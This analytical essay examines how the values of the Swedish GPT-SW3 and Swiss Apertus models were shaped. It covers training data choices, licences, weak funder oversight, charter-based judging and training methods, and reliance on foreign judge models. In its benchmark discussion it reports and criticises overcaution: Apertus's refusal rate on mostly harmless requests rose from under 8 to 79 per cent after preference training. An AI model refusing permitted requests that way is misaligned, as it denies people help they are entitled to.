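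Like the public broadcaster SVT, the GPT-SW3 team used public money and professional judgement at a distance from politicians. But parliament gave SVT a short statement of values to work from and gave viewers a place to complain, and GPT-SW3 had neither. Journalists also have long-established codes on political fairness, and few machine-learning researchers have any training in them. Everyone can rewatch a news bulletin that draws a complaint, but a language model may answer each user differently.

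The comparison with universities also fails because people are likely to use a national model through a council website or a hospital's record system, where they may not know who made it and can't choose another. By contrast, a historian who writes a hostile book about the Swedish monarchy puts her name on it, and a colleague can reply with another book. AI Sweden also isn't a university. It belongs to Lindholmen Science Park, a company in Gothenburg, so the legal protection for university research probably doesn't cover its staff.

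The researchers were also less independent than SVT, whose funding parliament sets for years at a time. They relied on short grants and borrowed computers, and Ekgren and colleagues write that a lack of funding and computers held them back.

### From a project for public agencies to an open model

GPT-SW3 grew partly out of an earlier project for government agencies, according to AI Sweden's *Why do we need a large GPT for Swedish*. The state innovation agency, Vinnova, gave that project SEK 6.6 million from November 2019 (Vinnova, *Language models for Swedish authorities*). RISE, a state-owned research institute, supplied some of the researchers. WASP, a research programme financed mainly by the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, arranged access to Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University. The foundation also donated the money for Berzelius.

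*Lessons Learned from GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2022) describes a first version with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on about 100 gigabytes of Swedish text in two and a half days on 128 AI chips. AI Sweden presented it in December 2021 (AI Sweden, *What would you do with a large, generative language model*, 2022). The researchers then applied for more computing time, planning models of 20, 40 and 175 billion parameters, the last as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 (NSC, *Language models for Swedish in collaboration with AI Sweden and RISE*).

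The team stopped at 40 billion parameters. The finished family has six sizes, starting at 126 million parameters, all trained on about 320 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and computer code. Ekgren and colleagues estimate that training took 560,000 GPU hours, less than a tenth of the GPU hours used in the final run for Apertus.

Vinnova's *GPT-SW3* lists a second grant of SEK 6.1 million, from September 2022 to September 2024, for testing the models with public bodies and companies. Estimates that put the Swedish government's contribution at about $560,000 seem to count only this grant. The two grants total SEK 12.8 million, or roughly $1.2 million, though the first also paid for other language models. This total excludes the computing time and a third Vinnova contract that Ekgren and colleagues list.

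From the winter of 2022–23, AI Sweden gave the GPT-SW3 weights only to approved applicants. Gillblad (2023), in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, explained that people could use the models to produce hateful or misleading text, and that the models might reveal sensitive information from their training data. In November 2023, AI Sweden released the models to everyone. Sahlgren (2023), in *Open release of GPT-SW3*, called this the end of the development phase.

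### The decisions on record

The papers use "we" throughout, so a reader can trace a decision to the team but not to a person. In the table, "data team" means the eight researchers at AI Sweden and RISE who wrote *The Nordic Pile*, and "model team" means the nine who wrote the 2023 paper on the model. Most of these researchers belonged to both teams.

| Subject | Decision | Who made it | Stated ground |
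| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online forums | Include 34 GB from Flashback, 29 GB from Familjeliv and 59 GB from Reddit | Data team | A range of styles, topics and social groups |
| English books | Include 95 GB from a collection called Books3 | Data team | High quality; few books from other sources |
| Risky or poor sources | Leave out sources full of personal data, text extracted from PDFs and machine-made subtitles | Data team | Privacy; text quality |
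| Controversial content | Keep it | Data team | Removing it would narrow the model's uses |
| Flagged words | Drop web pages with four or more, or three different ones; exempt forums and books | Data team | Text quality; one fixed limit because resources were short |
| Languages | Drop most text outside Danish, English, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish | Data team | A data set for the North Germanic languages |
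| Weights | Raise Swedish from 26 to 35 per cent; cut English from 40 to 23 per cent | Model team, by hand | A representative and balanced mix |
| Example answers | Use three public collections and a new set based on a Swedish medicines catalogue | Model team | Quality; a wide range of topics and dialogue styles |
| First access rules | Require a link to a Nordic organisation; ban 13 uses | AI Sweden and Lindholmen Science Park | Caution about misuse; feedback before a wider release |
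| Open release | Allow modification and commercial use | AI Sweden | Transparency, wider access, economic value and reproducibility |

Every row includes a stated reason, while the public record lacks one for most of Falcon's later training. But some of the reasons are weak, and a few of the decisions are plainly political.

The clearest example is the use of two forums, Flashback, Sweden's best-known anonymous discussion site, and Familjeliv, which is about family life. The model team gave Swedish conversation extra weight, so the model was trained on each forum post about twice and each ordinary Swedish web page about once. By the published figures, the two forums supplied roughly 28 per cent of the Swedish training text. The training text also included speeches from the Swedish parliament, but the data team had nearly 90 times as much text from the forums.

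Including Flashback fits awkwardly with the rule against sources full of personal data, because the forum is famous for threads in which anonymous users name crime suspects. The filter for flagged words doesn't help, since it applied only to pages from Common Crawl. A long newspaper report of a rape trial could therefore be removed for containing three different flagged words, while a Flashback thread about the same trial stayed in.

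Ekgren and colleagues had serious reasons to filter lightly. Their 2022 paper cites a study that found heavily filtered data failed to represent minority groups, and they needed all the Swedish text they could get. They described their approach as "minimum filtering", although they had removed documents with obscene words from the first corpus. The technology does not determine how much to filter, and a Swede who wanted the national model to be polite about immigrants might have chosen differently, as the Apertus team did with its toxicity filter.

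The language filter affected fewer pages, but its choice of languages is harder to judge. Sweden recognises five national minority languages (Finnish, Meänkieli, Sami, Romani and Yiddish), and its Language Act gives public bodies a duty to protect and promote them. None of the five was on the list of supported languages. That makes sense for a model of the North Germanic languages, and there may have been too little text in some of the others to train on. But if a ministry had written the model's mandate, it would very likely have considered these languages.

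The first access rules were even more political. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license* names Lindholmen Science Park as the licensor, the closest thing the model has to a legal owner. The company adapted the terms from the licence for BLOOM, a model built by an international group of volunteer researchers. The terms forbade anyone to use GPT-SW3 to generate information for law enforcement, the courts, immigration or asylum processes. The company had in effect barred the Swedish Migration Agency from using a publicly funded model in asylum cases, at a time when migration dominated Swedish politics. Many people would support that ban, but it came from a foreign template, and the only justification in the licence is general remarks about discrimination and sensitive information. Another clause banned medical advice, although the only example answers the team compiled itself came from a medicines catalogue.

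Ekgren and colleagues describe the later licence as a slightly modified version of Apache 2.0. ScanCode LicenseDB's *AI Sweden LLM AI Model License Agreement 2023* classes it as "Proprietary Free". Under AI Sweden's *GPT SW3 Model Guidelines*, users who break the rules may lose their licence, and anyone with a concern about the model should contact Lindholmen Science Park, the company that issued the rules.

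### An aim to represent everyone

None of these documents contains a statement of Swedish or Nordic values. Gillblad came closest in the announcement of the restricted release, writing that GPT-SW3 should represent the whole Swedish language "and by extension, the entire Swedish population". In the 2023 paper, Ekgren and colleagues also hoped to achieve "cultural and linguistic" representativeness through an informed choice of sources.

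Training a model on Swedish text doesn't make it representative of Sweden's population. Someone who posts on the Flashback forum every night for ten years contributes far more text than a neighbour who never writes online, and people who are very old or have recently moved to Sweden probably contribute least. In the data sheet published with the models, AI Sweden describes the collection as fairly representative of Swedish internet discussion and the public sector, but acknowledges that it doesn't necessarily reflect the entire population.

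Even with perfectly representative training text, someone would still have to decide how a chatbot built on the model should behave. In the 2022 tests, the first version could continue a parliamentary exchange by arguing against the previous speaker. When the researchers gave it the opening of the King's 2018 Christmas speech, it finished the speech and added an instruction to applaud.

The example answers did part of that job. The three public collections came from abroad: Dolly from the American company Databricks, OpenAssistant from volunteers around the world, and a selection from the Open Instruction Generalist. The team used GPT-SW3 to translate Dolly and OpenAssistant into Nordic languages. Ekgren and colleagues do not describe a later preference-alignment stage, in which a team could have rewarded answers that followed Swedish principles.

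The researchers may well have thought it was not their place to write a list of values. That modesty would be defensible, and perhaps wiser than writing a charter for a country and surveying a few residents afterwards. But they still had to choose between forum posts and parliamentary speeches for the training data, and without a statement of aims, no outsider could judge whether they had chosen well.

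### What the funder could see

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal and whoever carries it out an agent. The agent usually knows more about the work and may want something slightly different. Suppose the agent gains *g* by following its own preference, the principal notices with probability *p*, and the agent loses *c* if caught. A self-interested agent will then follow its own preference whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *c*. A homeowner has this problem with a builder, but can see whether the roof leaks. For a decision about a model's values, *p* may be close to zero, because a funder can't see a threshold in the finished model and seldom knows that anyone chose it.

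Vinnova's public records of GPT-SW3 suggest that the agency had little information for judging the project. The project members wrote the descriptions of both grants themselves, and each page carries a notice that the agency's editors have not looked at the text. In the first, they reported that the project had met its objective "by a large margin" and had been the driving force in making the public sector a leader in applying Swedish language models. Neither description mentions forums, filters or minority languages. Vinnova may have received fuller reports in private, but because several organisations supplied money, staff or computers, each had a reason to assume that another was monitoring the project.

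The researchers may also have wanted something different from what the funder paid for. Vinnova's first grant was for language models that public authorities could use. Ekgren and colleagues write that the main goal of GPT-SW3 was to give Nordic researchers full access to the weights of a model in their own languages. The two aims overlap a good deal, and a team may describe its work differently to a funder and to fellow scientists. Still, when the partners in the second project tested the models, they reported weak performance compared with other models, along with legal and technical obstacles. To their credit, the researchers published that result themselves.

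In the 2023 paper, they also call the debate about catastrophic risks "greatly exaggerated", argue that the real danger is a concentration of power in a few companies, and ask regulators not to hinder open models. They then released their own model openly, which may have been the right decision but was also what you would expect from their stated views.

None of this amounts to misconduct, because nobody had given the researchers instructions to defy. Principal-agent theory assumes that the principal wants something in particular, but Vinnova, the funder, expressed no public view on how a Swedish model should treat immigration or the monarchy. The theory better explains why Vinnova never found out that it could have given instructions on such questions.

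### Whether publication and peer review are enough

Defenders of research teams can reasonably reply that scientists publish their methods, rivals look for mistakes, and a team that hid its preferences in the data would risk its reputation. A minister's private telephone call leaves no such record. In the theory's terms, publication raises *p* without requiring the funder to understand the details.

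GPT-SW3's training data is well documented. Readers can calculate from the published tables how heavily the model relied on Flashback, and the team also released the code for its filters. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT-SW3*, an outside review of the model's openness, notes that the model card covers the sources and the curation process extensively. But the researchers couldn't share the finished data set because European law did not allow it, so critics can't search the cleaned text to see which forum threads remained after filtering.

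Peer review contributed less. Both papers on the model went through language technology conferences, whose reviewers mainly judge whether the methods are sound and the results useful to others. It was not their job to ask whether Swedish taxpayers would want text from Familjeliv to count for more than text from parliament. *The Nordic Pile*, which contains most of the decisions about values, appears to have come out only as a preprint. It mentions 16 filters but lists 15, a harmless error that a careful reviewer might have caught.

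The team's published tests didn't measure the models' values either. The 2023 paper reports how well the models predict unseen text and how they score on English-language tests of reasoning and knowledge. The largest GPT-SW3 predicted text better than Falcon 40B in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, but worse in English. The researchers had no suitable benchmarks for generative models in the Nordic languages and published no test of political opinions or hostile language.

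*SAGA* (2026), a study of methods for improving Nordic models, finds that a GPT-SW3 model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 87.3 per cent on the study's main measure in Danish, while Phi-4, a multilingual Microsoft model with 14 billion, scored 76.8. The study attributes the smaller model's better grasp of grammar to its Nordic training. This is a real success for the team, and results like it attract other scientists to such models.

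The restricted release could have brought in different critics. According to Ekgren and colleagues, it lasted about six months (the two announcements are nearly ten months apart) and revealed "no significant flaws or adversarial effects". But applicants needed a link to a Nordic company, university or public body and a plan for using the model, so an asylum seekers' association or a Sami parent was unlikely to apply. The team had already warned in its model card that GPT-SW3 could produce hateful and discriminatory text, so "no significant flaws" presumably meant no flaws worse than the team expected.

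Books3, which held nearly 200,000 books, many of them pirated, was the only source that outsiders challenged successfully. In August 2023 a Danish group that represents authors and publishers had it removed from its main host. The group was targeting the collection in general, not GPT-SW3 in particular, and it succeeded because copyright gave it a legal claim. A Swede who reads the same kind of published record and objects to the weight given to Flashback has no such claim.

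In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for a legislature to supervise agencies. It can send out patrols to look for trouble, or it can install fire alarms that citizens pull when they notice some. Publication by a research team works like a fire alarm, and for GPT-SW3 it worked fairly well, but no one had been given the job of responding. There is still a case for letting researchers set thresholds and weights, but not for giving them the final say on minority languages or asylum, where their expertise gives them no better claim to decide than anyone else.

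### After GPT-SW3

In 2024, AI Sweden adapted Meta's Llama 3 instead of continuing GPT-SW3 as a separate national line. AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025) reports that its language team was by then working on four EU projects, including OpenEuroLLM. In Sweden, the organisation is developing Svea, a shared digital assistant for the public sector, with customised models for searching information held by municipalities, regions and agencies. A Nordic-Baltic centre that opened in October 2025 has started a network to coordinate work on models in the Nordic languages.

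Magnus Sahlgren, who heads the language team's research, now says that users need to know how a model was trained partly so they can be confident it is adapted to "European values", but he doesn't list those values. His team coordinates fine-tuning and other training after pretraining within OpenEuroLLM, so many of the decisions about how the European model answers contested questions will start with the same small group.

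## Whether a written charter changes what a model says

The GPT-SW3 researchers never wrote down how a Swedish model should answer contested questions, so nobody can check whether their training produced the intended answers. The Apertus team wrote its principles in a charter and published how it trained on them, including several results unfavorable to the charter.

People will disagree about what a charter is for, depending on whether they want citizens, a government or researchers to govern the model. If citizens govern it, the charter should bind the people who train the model, roughly as a law binds officials, and they owe the public an explanation when they depart from it. A government could make the charter a condition of funding and send an auditor. Researchers who decide for themselves can treat the charter as one target among many and weigh it against others, such as skill at mathematics.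 The Apertus team has mostly taken this last approach, though it has been unusually open about it.

### Which questions fell under the charter

For version 1.0, Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the charter only to questions they classed as controversial. They took most of their questions from a public collection made for preference alignment. A language model, whose instructions included examples of each level, rated every question for "ideological sensitivity" from 0 to 3.

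| Level | Meaning | Example in the instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | One correct answer, whatever your ideology | What is the capital of France? |
| 1 | Some interpretation, broad consensus | What are the main causes of economic inflation? |
| 2 | Ideology could affect the framing | How can communities reduce crime rates? |
| 3 | Ideology shapes the core of the answer | What is the most ethical approach to addressing income inequality? |

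The second example is odd because the instructions treat the causes of inflation as the same kind of question as how to write a professional email, even though politicians and economists have disagreed about those causes for decades.

The team then merged the four levels into two without stating the cutoff. That cutoff could determine whether the charter applied to a question such as whether bans on face coverings improve public safety, which closely resembles the one about crime.

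The result was 380,537 uncontroversial questions and 72,698 controversial ones, or 16 per cent of the total. Besides the questions the classifier picked, the controversial group includes prompts the team added from a collection of toxic text and from PRISM, a set of conversations in which people discuss values and controversies with chatbots.

Volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL supplied the 800 human labels used to choose the classifier. The best of the 16 combinations of instructions and model agreed with these labels 73 per cent of the time, and the worst 59 per cent. The twelve accuracy rates published for three of the models all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 214, so the test probably covered 214 questions with three or four labels each. The best combination got three more questions right than the best one using Meta's Llama, but in a sample of that size, chance alone could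 move the 73 per cent by about six points either way.

The volunteers often disagreed with one another too. They were unanimous on 52 per cent of the questions, and any two of them agreed 66 per cent of the time. Some of the classifier's errors are therefore disputes about what counts as controversial. People at two technical universities are also a narrow group to decide what counts. In 2020 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have made it easier to shoot wolves, and a sheep farmer in Valais might well find a question about wolf numbers controversial when a doctoral student in Lausanne considers it a matter of biology.

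Probably fewer than 27 per cent of all the questions ended up in the wrong group, because many are plain mathematics or programming, which any classifier can recognise. The errors are likely to cluster among questions about crime, schools, health and money, where the choice of standard matters most.

"Controversial" also covered more than politics. The published examples of sensitive prompts include a question about how the conflict involving Russia can end and an instruction to flood online forums with false health claims about vaccines. Any developer would want its model to refuse the vaccine prompt, with or without a Swiss charter.

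### Scoring an answer from 1 to 9

The team next collected answers to the controversial questions. Ten came from Apertus after fine-tuning. Others came from five existing models, which the team told to adopt personas from a library of 200,000 and one persona based on the charter. This gave the judge a wide range of views to compare.

For each answer, the judge model received the whole charter, the question and the answer, with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 9 and give only the number. The team then averaged the nine possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge put 50 per cent on a 7, 30 per cent on an 8 and 20 per cent on a 6, the answer scored 7.1. In a second round, the judge compared the five best answers to each question in pairs.

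The charter's clauses are numbered so that a judge can base its ratings on particular passages. This judge gave no reasons, so there is no record of why an answer got its score. A critic who finds a low score for a speech in favour of abolishing the army can't tell whether the judge marked it down under clause 7.6, on careful steps, or for bad writing.

The team tested the judge by having a language model make a good answer worse step by step, then checking whether the judge's scores fell in the same order. The instructions suggested adding wrong facts, contradictions, typing errors, missing parts and bad logic, and they required each flaw to be hard to miss. None of the suggested flaws concerned neutrality, consensus or local decision-making, so a judge could pass this test by recognising bad writing, without applying Article 7.

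Another test in the same report drew on the charter, but only on its article on preventing harm. The team had a language model derive nine classes of harmful behaviour from this article, then write scenarios and prompts for each class. One class, undermining humanitarian or international efforts, reflects a fairly Swiss concern. The team warns that the machine-written test cases include no legitimate requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

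### How QRPO turned scores into training

A score affects a model only once a training method uses it. The Apertus 1.0 team used Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which ranks each answer against the model's typical answers. Simon Matrenok, who is listed first on the paper *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), also worked on Apertus.

The method first has the model produce *n* reference answers to a question, and the judge scores them. For any answer *y* with score *r*(*y*), the quantile reward is the share of reference answers that score no higher:

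*q*(*y*) = (number of reference answers with a score ≤ *r*(*y*)) / *n*

The Apertus team used *n* = 10. Suppose the question is whether a country should ban face coverings, and the model's ten answers score 4.2, 4.9, 5.3, 5.8, 6.1, 6.4, 6.6, 7.0, 7.3 and 7.9. Another model's answer that scores 6.8 does at least as well as seven of them, so its quantile reward is 0.7. An answer that scores 7.5 gets 0.9, and one that scores 8.2 gets 1.

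Training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the answers:

[ *q*(*y*) − *b* log *Z* − *b* log( *p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*) ) ]²

Here *p*₀(*y*) is the probability of the answer before this stage and *p*(*y*) is its probability afterwards. The constant *b* controls how much the probabilities can change, with a smaller *b* allowing larger changes. *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. In most methods of this family, *Z* can't be calculated exactly because it depends on every answer the model could give. Here it can, because quantiles spread the model's own answers evenly between 0 and 1, so *Z* is always *b*(e^(1/*b*) − 1).

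The expression reaches zero when *p*/*p*₀ equals e^(*q*/*b*)/*Z*. For Apertus, *b* averaged about 0.03, which gives these targets:

| Judge's score | Reference answers at or below it | Quantile reward | Target probability, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.2 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 33 times as high |
| 7.5 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 times as high |
| 6.8 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | About 1/660 as high |

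Training moves the model only part of the way to these targets, but they still show which answers it makes more or less likely. The break-even point is a quantile of about 0.89, so only answers near the top of the model's range become more likely. The method makes the answer with 6.8 less likely, even though it ranks above most of what the model would have said.

A charter score of 7 therefore earns no fixed reward. The best of a model's ten answers gets a quantile reward of 1 even if all ten ignore subsidiarity, and training suppresses most of the ten even if they all follow the charter closely. QRPO trains a model towards whichever of its answers the judge ranks higher, but it sets no minimum standard.

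Only 226 of the 4,184,087 fine-tuning examples were charter examples. It is hard to tell how much all the charter training changed version 1.0's answers. Xu and colleagues list a charter-alignment benchmark among the tests they added for version 1.5, so the first team had no such score to report at release.

### What changed in version 1.5

In the published recipe for version 1.5, the main preference stage treats all questions the same way, whether or not they are controversial. A short, separate stage then applies the charter.

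The main stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. For each of roughly 243,000 questions, the smaller model (8 billion parameters) produces 12 answers and the larger one (70 billion) produces eight. A judge model rates each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Training then makes the highest-rated answer more likely and the lowest-rated one less likely. The judge's instructions cover correctness, clarity and informativeness, but don't mention a charter, a country or any political value. About one question in nine comes from a safety collection, and the rest cover science, programming, mathematics and general conversation.

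When the team applied the smaller model's method directly to the larger model, its answers became short and brittle, so they added a first step using a fixed set of answers from 24 other models. A judge had scored these answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. The charter wasn't among these criteria either.

Fine-tuning on the charter shrank as well, to 88 examples out of about 3.7 million, or one in 42,000.

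### Charter training by self-distillation

The final stage uses self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate its own behavior when given extra help, until it behaves that way without the help.

1. The model answers a question. It does so 16 times for each question.
2. A judge model receives the question, the answer and all 11 articles of the charter. It writes one or two sentences on how the answer could follow the charter better.
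3. A frozen copy of the model receives the question together with this feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. The program calculates how likely the copy, with the feedback in view, would have been to choose each token of the original answer.
4. Training shifts the model's own probabilities towards those of the copy. The model sees only the question, so it has to learn to behave as if it had received the feedback.

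Suppose the model begins an answer about face coverings with "Countries should ban". The judge might write that the answer takes a side before explaining the disagreement. The copy sees this note, so after "Countries" it would give "should" a lower probability and "disagree" a higher one. The model then learns to make the same change without the note.

SDPO gives much more detailed guidance than QRPO, which attaches a single number to a whole answer. Its feedback is also easier to inspect because it is in plain English. But the judge is instructed not to quote principle numbers, so an outsider would again have to guess which clause prompted a correction. The judge is also instructed to focus on the most important improvements, which leaves it to determine which of the 68 clauses matters most in each case.

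The choice of questions narrows the charter further. The team used 8,354 English-language safety prompts from the company Gretel because, it reasoned, the charter affects answers to such prompts most. It also tried three other sets, including PRISM, which has conversations about values and controversy, but kept the Gretel prompts because they raised charter alignment most. So the charter stage for a model from Switzerland, which has four national languages, consisted of English questions, mostly about harm. Feedback on those is likely to draw on Article 4, on preventing harm, far more often than on Article 7, which has most of the Swiss material.

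The whole run took two hours on 128 GPUs, or 256 GPU hours from an allocation of nine million. The team kept it short to preserve what the model had already learned.

### The price in mathematics

Xu and colleagues compared having the model criticise its own answers with having a separate judge model do it. Self-criticism scored higher on the charter, at 73.2 per cent against 67.4, but it lowered mathematics performance by roughly 3 per cent, so the team chose the separate judge.

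This is the clearest case on record of a national model's builders trading stated values against skill. They gave up almost six points of charter alignment to save about three points in mathematics, and the report doesn't explain why that was the right choice.

Even with the outside judge, the released 8B model did worse on math after the charter stage when its optional thinking mode was off. Its score fell from 44.6 to 41.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 80.7 to 78.6 on GSM8K, a set of school problems. With thinking mode on, so that the model writes out its reasoning first, its score rose from 59.3 to 60.3 on MATH and from 84.7 to 86.7 on GSM8K. The loss seems to affect quick answers more than careful ones, so it looks rather smaller than the team feared.

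The team released the larger model without the charter stage, SDPO, because its abilities had declined in trials, most visibly in mathematics. After the release, the engineers found that the decline was caused by inconsistent tokenizer settings between the preference run and the charter run, not by the charter. Training was stable once they corrected the settings. Charter alignment rose by 2.4 per cent and coding by 1.1, while conversation fell by 1.2 and most other abilities stayed the same.

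The downloadable 70B model is still the one without charter training, and its published recipe includes the charter only in those 88 fine-tuning examples. The system prompt doesn't make up for this. For version 1.0, the team recommended a prompt that summarized the charter, but the default prompt that Xu and colleagues print for version 1.5 has two sentences, covering who made the model and what it can process. LM Studio's longer prompt includes lines on consensus and gradual change, but it affects only people who use it.

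The technical report discloses all of this, but its abstract describes the charter as guiding the alignment stages. A canton that chose the larger model because of that sentence could easily believe, mistakenly, that the model had been trained with the charter.

### Where the charter score rose

The benchmark for charter alignment measures a model's win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to a rival's, corrected for the length of the answers. AlpacaEval, a common test of general conversation, works the same way but without a charter. The table shows both scores at each stage of version 1.5, along with the percentage of requests the model refuses from a set of requests, most of which sound harmful but aren't.

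| After this stage | Charter, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Refusals, 8B | Charter, 70B | AlpacaEval, 70B | Refusals, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 41.7 | 22.6 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 20.6 | 7.6 | 50.9 | 25.9 | 24.7 |
| General preference training | 56.8 | 32.7 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Charter training | 66.7 | 42.7 | 81.5 | Not in release | Not in release | Not in release |

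General preference training, which never used the charter, raised the charter score by 22.5 points in the smaller model and 21.3 in the larger. Charter training added 9.9 points to the smaller model's score and, in the corrected trial, 2.4 per cent (presumably percentage points) to the larger model's.

The reinforcement learning stage rewards a model for solving mathematics problems, passing programming tests and following instructions that a program can check. Surprisingly, it raised the larger model's charter score by 9.2 points, almost four times as much as charter training later did.

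The larger model's 2.4-point gain may understate what the charter stage can do. That model already won 72 per cent of its comparisons, so it had less room to improve, and the team had designed the stage to be small. A longer run, or one with questions about politics instead of safety prompts, might have done more. The smaller model's 9.9 points are a real gain from two hours of work. The charter stage therefore does change what a model says, at least in ways a judge can detect, but it is much less clear that the change reflects Swiss values.

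### What the score measures

One explanation is that most of the charter could have come from any developer, so any competent preference training will encourage the behavior it describes. If so, the high score is genuine, but another developer's principles would have produced a similar score.

The two scores in the table tend to move together, which supports this. Across the seven checkpoints, the correlation between the charter score and AlpacaEval is about 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation, although seven related checkpoints are a small sample. Charter training itself raised AlpacaEval by 10.0 points, almost exactly as much as it raised the charter score. The corrected 70B run is an exception, since its charter score rose while its conversation score fell slightly.

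Judge models may also be bad at telling virtues apart. When Xu and colleagues had one rate about 6.2 million answers separately for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions, the correlations between the four sets of ratings ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Some of this correlation arose because the models that wrote the answers differed greatly in ability. In a similar collection, the correlations were still between 0.64 and 0.75 after the team removed the effects of the question and the answering model. The team concluded that it could safely use helpfulness alone. If a judge rates honesty and helpfulness so similarly, its ratings for following the charter probably also reflect general quality in large part.

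A model can improve its charter score while getting worse in other ways. In an early experiment, the team tried three settings for preference training on the fine-tuned 70B model from version 1.0. The most aggressive setting raised the charter score from 21.9 to 50.8, while the two gentler ones reached only 27.4 and 32.2. But it also cut the average answer from 280 tokens to 160 and pushed mathematics and coding below where they had started, leaving the model with the worst coding performance of the three.

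The refusal results support the same conclusion. After general preference training, the smaller model refused 79 per cent of the requests in the refusal test, up from less than 8 per cent. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. Refusals also rose a little during charter training, even though the charter discourages paternalism as well as harm and the SDPO judge's instructions include a warning against teaching the model to refuse too much. A model can therefore become far more reluctant to help with harmless requests while its charter score doubles. Perhaps the benchmark contains few such requests, or its judge scores cautious answers highly.

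The score isn't independent of the training, either, because the charter benchmark was among the tests the team used to guide its work. The team kept a separate group of tests, which it never consulted when choosing checkpoints, to see whether the gains held up elsewhere, but none of those tests measures charter alignment. The smaller model's average on them fell from 52.6 to 51.7 during charter training.

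A single average also doesn't show how well Apertus follows the clauses that would make it different from other models. A model could ignore the ten or so clauses on neutrality and still win most comparisons by being accurate and polite. Separate scores for each article would help and would take little extra work.

A stronger test would be to rewrite clause 7.6 to favour bold reform over careful steps, then have the judge score the same answers again. If the ranking hardly changed, the clause had little influence on the scores. A researcher could also give the judge a rival developer's principles. If those produced almost the same ranking, the charter would have worked mainly as a long request for good answers.

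The team has published versions of the smaller model from before and after charter training, so anyone can also ask both the same questions and compare their answers. The questions should cover topics on which the charter gives particular guidance, such as the speech for abolishing the army, a national ban on face coverings against the wishes of a canton, or women's suffrage in Appenzell Innerrhoden. Differences between the answers would show what the charter stage changed, without relying on a judge's score. Asking in German, French and Italian as well would show whether training on English prompts carried over to those languages.

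### Whether the charter bound the team

The team twice put mathematics ahead of the charter, in choosing the judge and in leaving the charter stage out of the larger model. Both decisions can be defended under the charter itself, because its second article requires sound reasoning and residents in the team's survey ranked that article first. A model that discusses consensus well but makes mathematical errors might serve those residents worse.

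The team didn't make this argument, though. It treated mathematics as separate from the charter and as something charter training might damage. The charter also doesn't state how much of another ability may be sacrificed for it, or how much of the charter may be sacrificed to keep that ability. Without such a rule, the people who run the benchmarks decide in the last weeks before a release, when a falling mathematics score is easier to see than a missing charter stage.

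Under Article 5, the model should admit when values conflict and explain the trade-off. The researchers partly applied that standard to themselves by publishing the 67.4 and the 73.2 side by side. A charter that bound them would also require them to disclose any decision to skip the charter stage in the release announcement and give a date for correcting it. The tokenizer has been fixed, so there is no longer a technical obstacle to a charter-trained 70B model. It is again up to the researchers to decide whether 2.4 per cent is worth a new release.

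## How much of a national model's values comes from foreign models

The judge that applied the Apertus charter in version 1.5 was Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When a team uses foreign models, some decisions about its own model's values may already have been made abroad. This complicates any proposal for who should govern a national model, whether citizens, ministers or researchers.

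Lu and colleagues tell governments that building a model from scratch gives them control over every part of training, including the model's values. They also warn that a team adapting an open-weight model often can't see exactly how its developer trained it. Apertus is a good test of this advice because the Swiss team trained its own weights but still relied on foreign models for much of the later work.

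### Four routes into a national model

Taiwan's status makes a useful example, since Qwen models tend to present the island as part of China while American models usually describe the question as disputed. An upstream model could pass on its position by four routes:

- As the starting model. A team that adapts an existing model copies all its weights, so the new model answers as the old one did until further training changes it.
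- As a source of training answers. The national model learns to imitate what the upstream model wrote, which may include its opinions, its style and less obvious traits.
- As the reward model. It scores answers by preferences it has already learned, and it doesn't read a charter.
- As the judge. It also scores or criticises answers, but it follows written instructions, which can include a charter.

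A scorer has less influence than a starting model, because it can only choose among answers the national model already gives. If all 12 of Apertus's answers about Taiwan describe a dispute, a judge that favors answers calling the island part of China has none to choose. A judge that writes comments, as in the charter stage of version 1.5, can have more influence, because its feedback may suggest something none of the answers contained.

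### The foreign models behind Apertus

| Route | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5, 8B | Apertus 1.5, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | None | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.0 |
| Training answers | Public collections; Llama and Qwen models | Public collections; Kimi, MiniMax, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models | The same, plus a pool of 24 models |
| Reward model | Skywork | None | None |
| Judge | Qwen | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-235B, then Qwen3.6-27B |

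Skywork, the Chinese company that developed the reward model, builds such models on other companies' language models, such as Llama and Qwen. So even the reward model used for version 1.0 was itself built on another company's model.

For version 1.5, most of the reasoning borrowed from other models is about mathematics. The team had a small Apertus model attempt each problem eight times and added a worked solution from a stronger model if the small one failed every time. Xu and colleagues report that about 88 per cent of the problems they checked from the largest mathematics collection needed a stronger model's solution, compared with 1 per cent of the instruction-following prompts. They generated some of these solutions with Google's Gemma and the Chinese models Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen, and took others from public collections.

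The conversations in other languages are closer to everyday use. The Swiss team started with a European collection and noticed that some answers contained the name of EuroLLM, an EU-funded model. To remove these traces, the team kept about 286,000 non-English conversations and had an American model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and two Chinese models, MiniMax and Qwen, write new answers.

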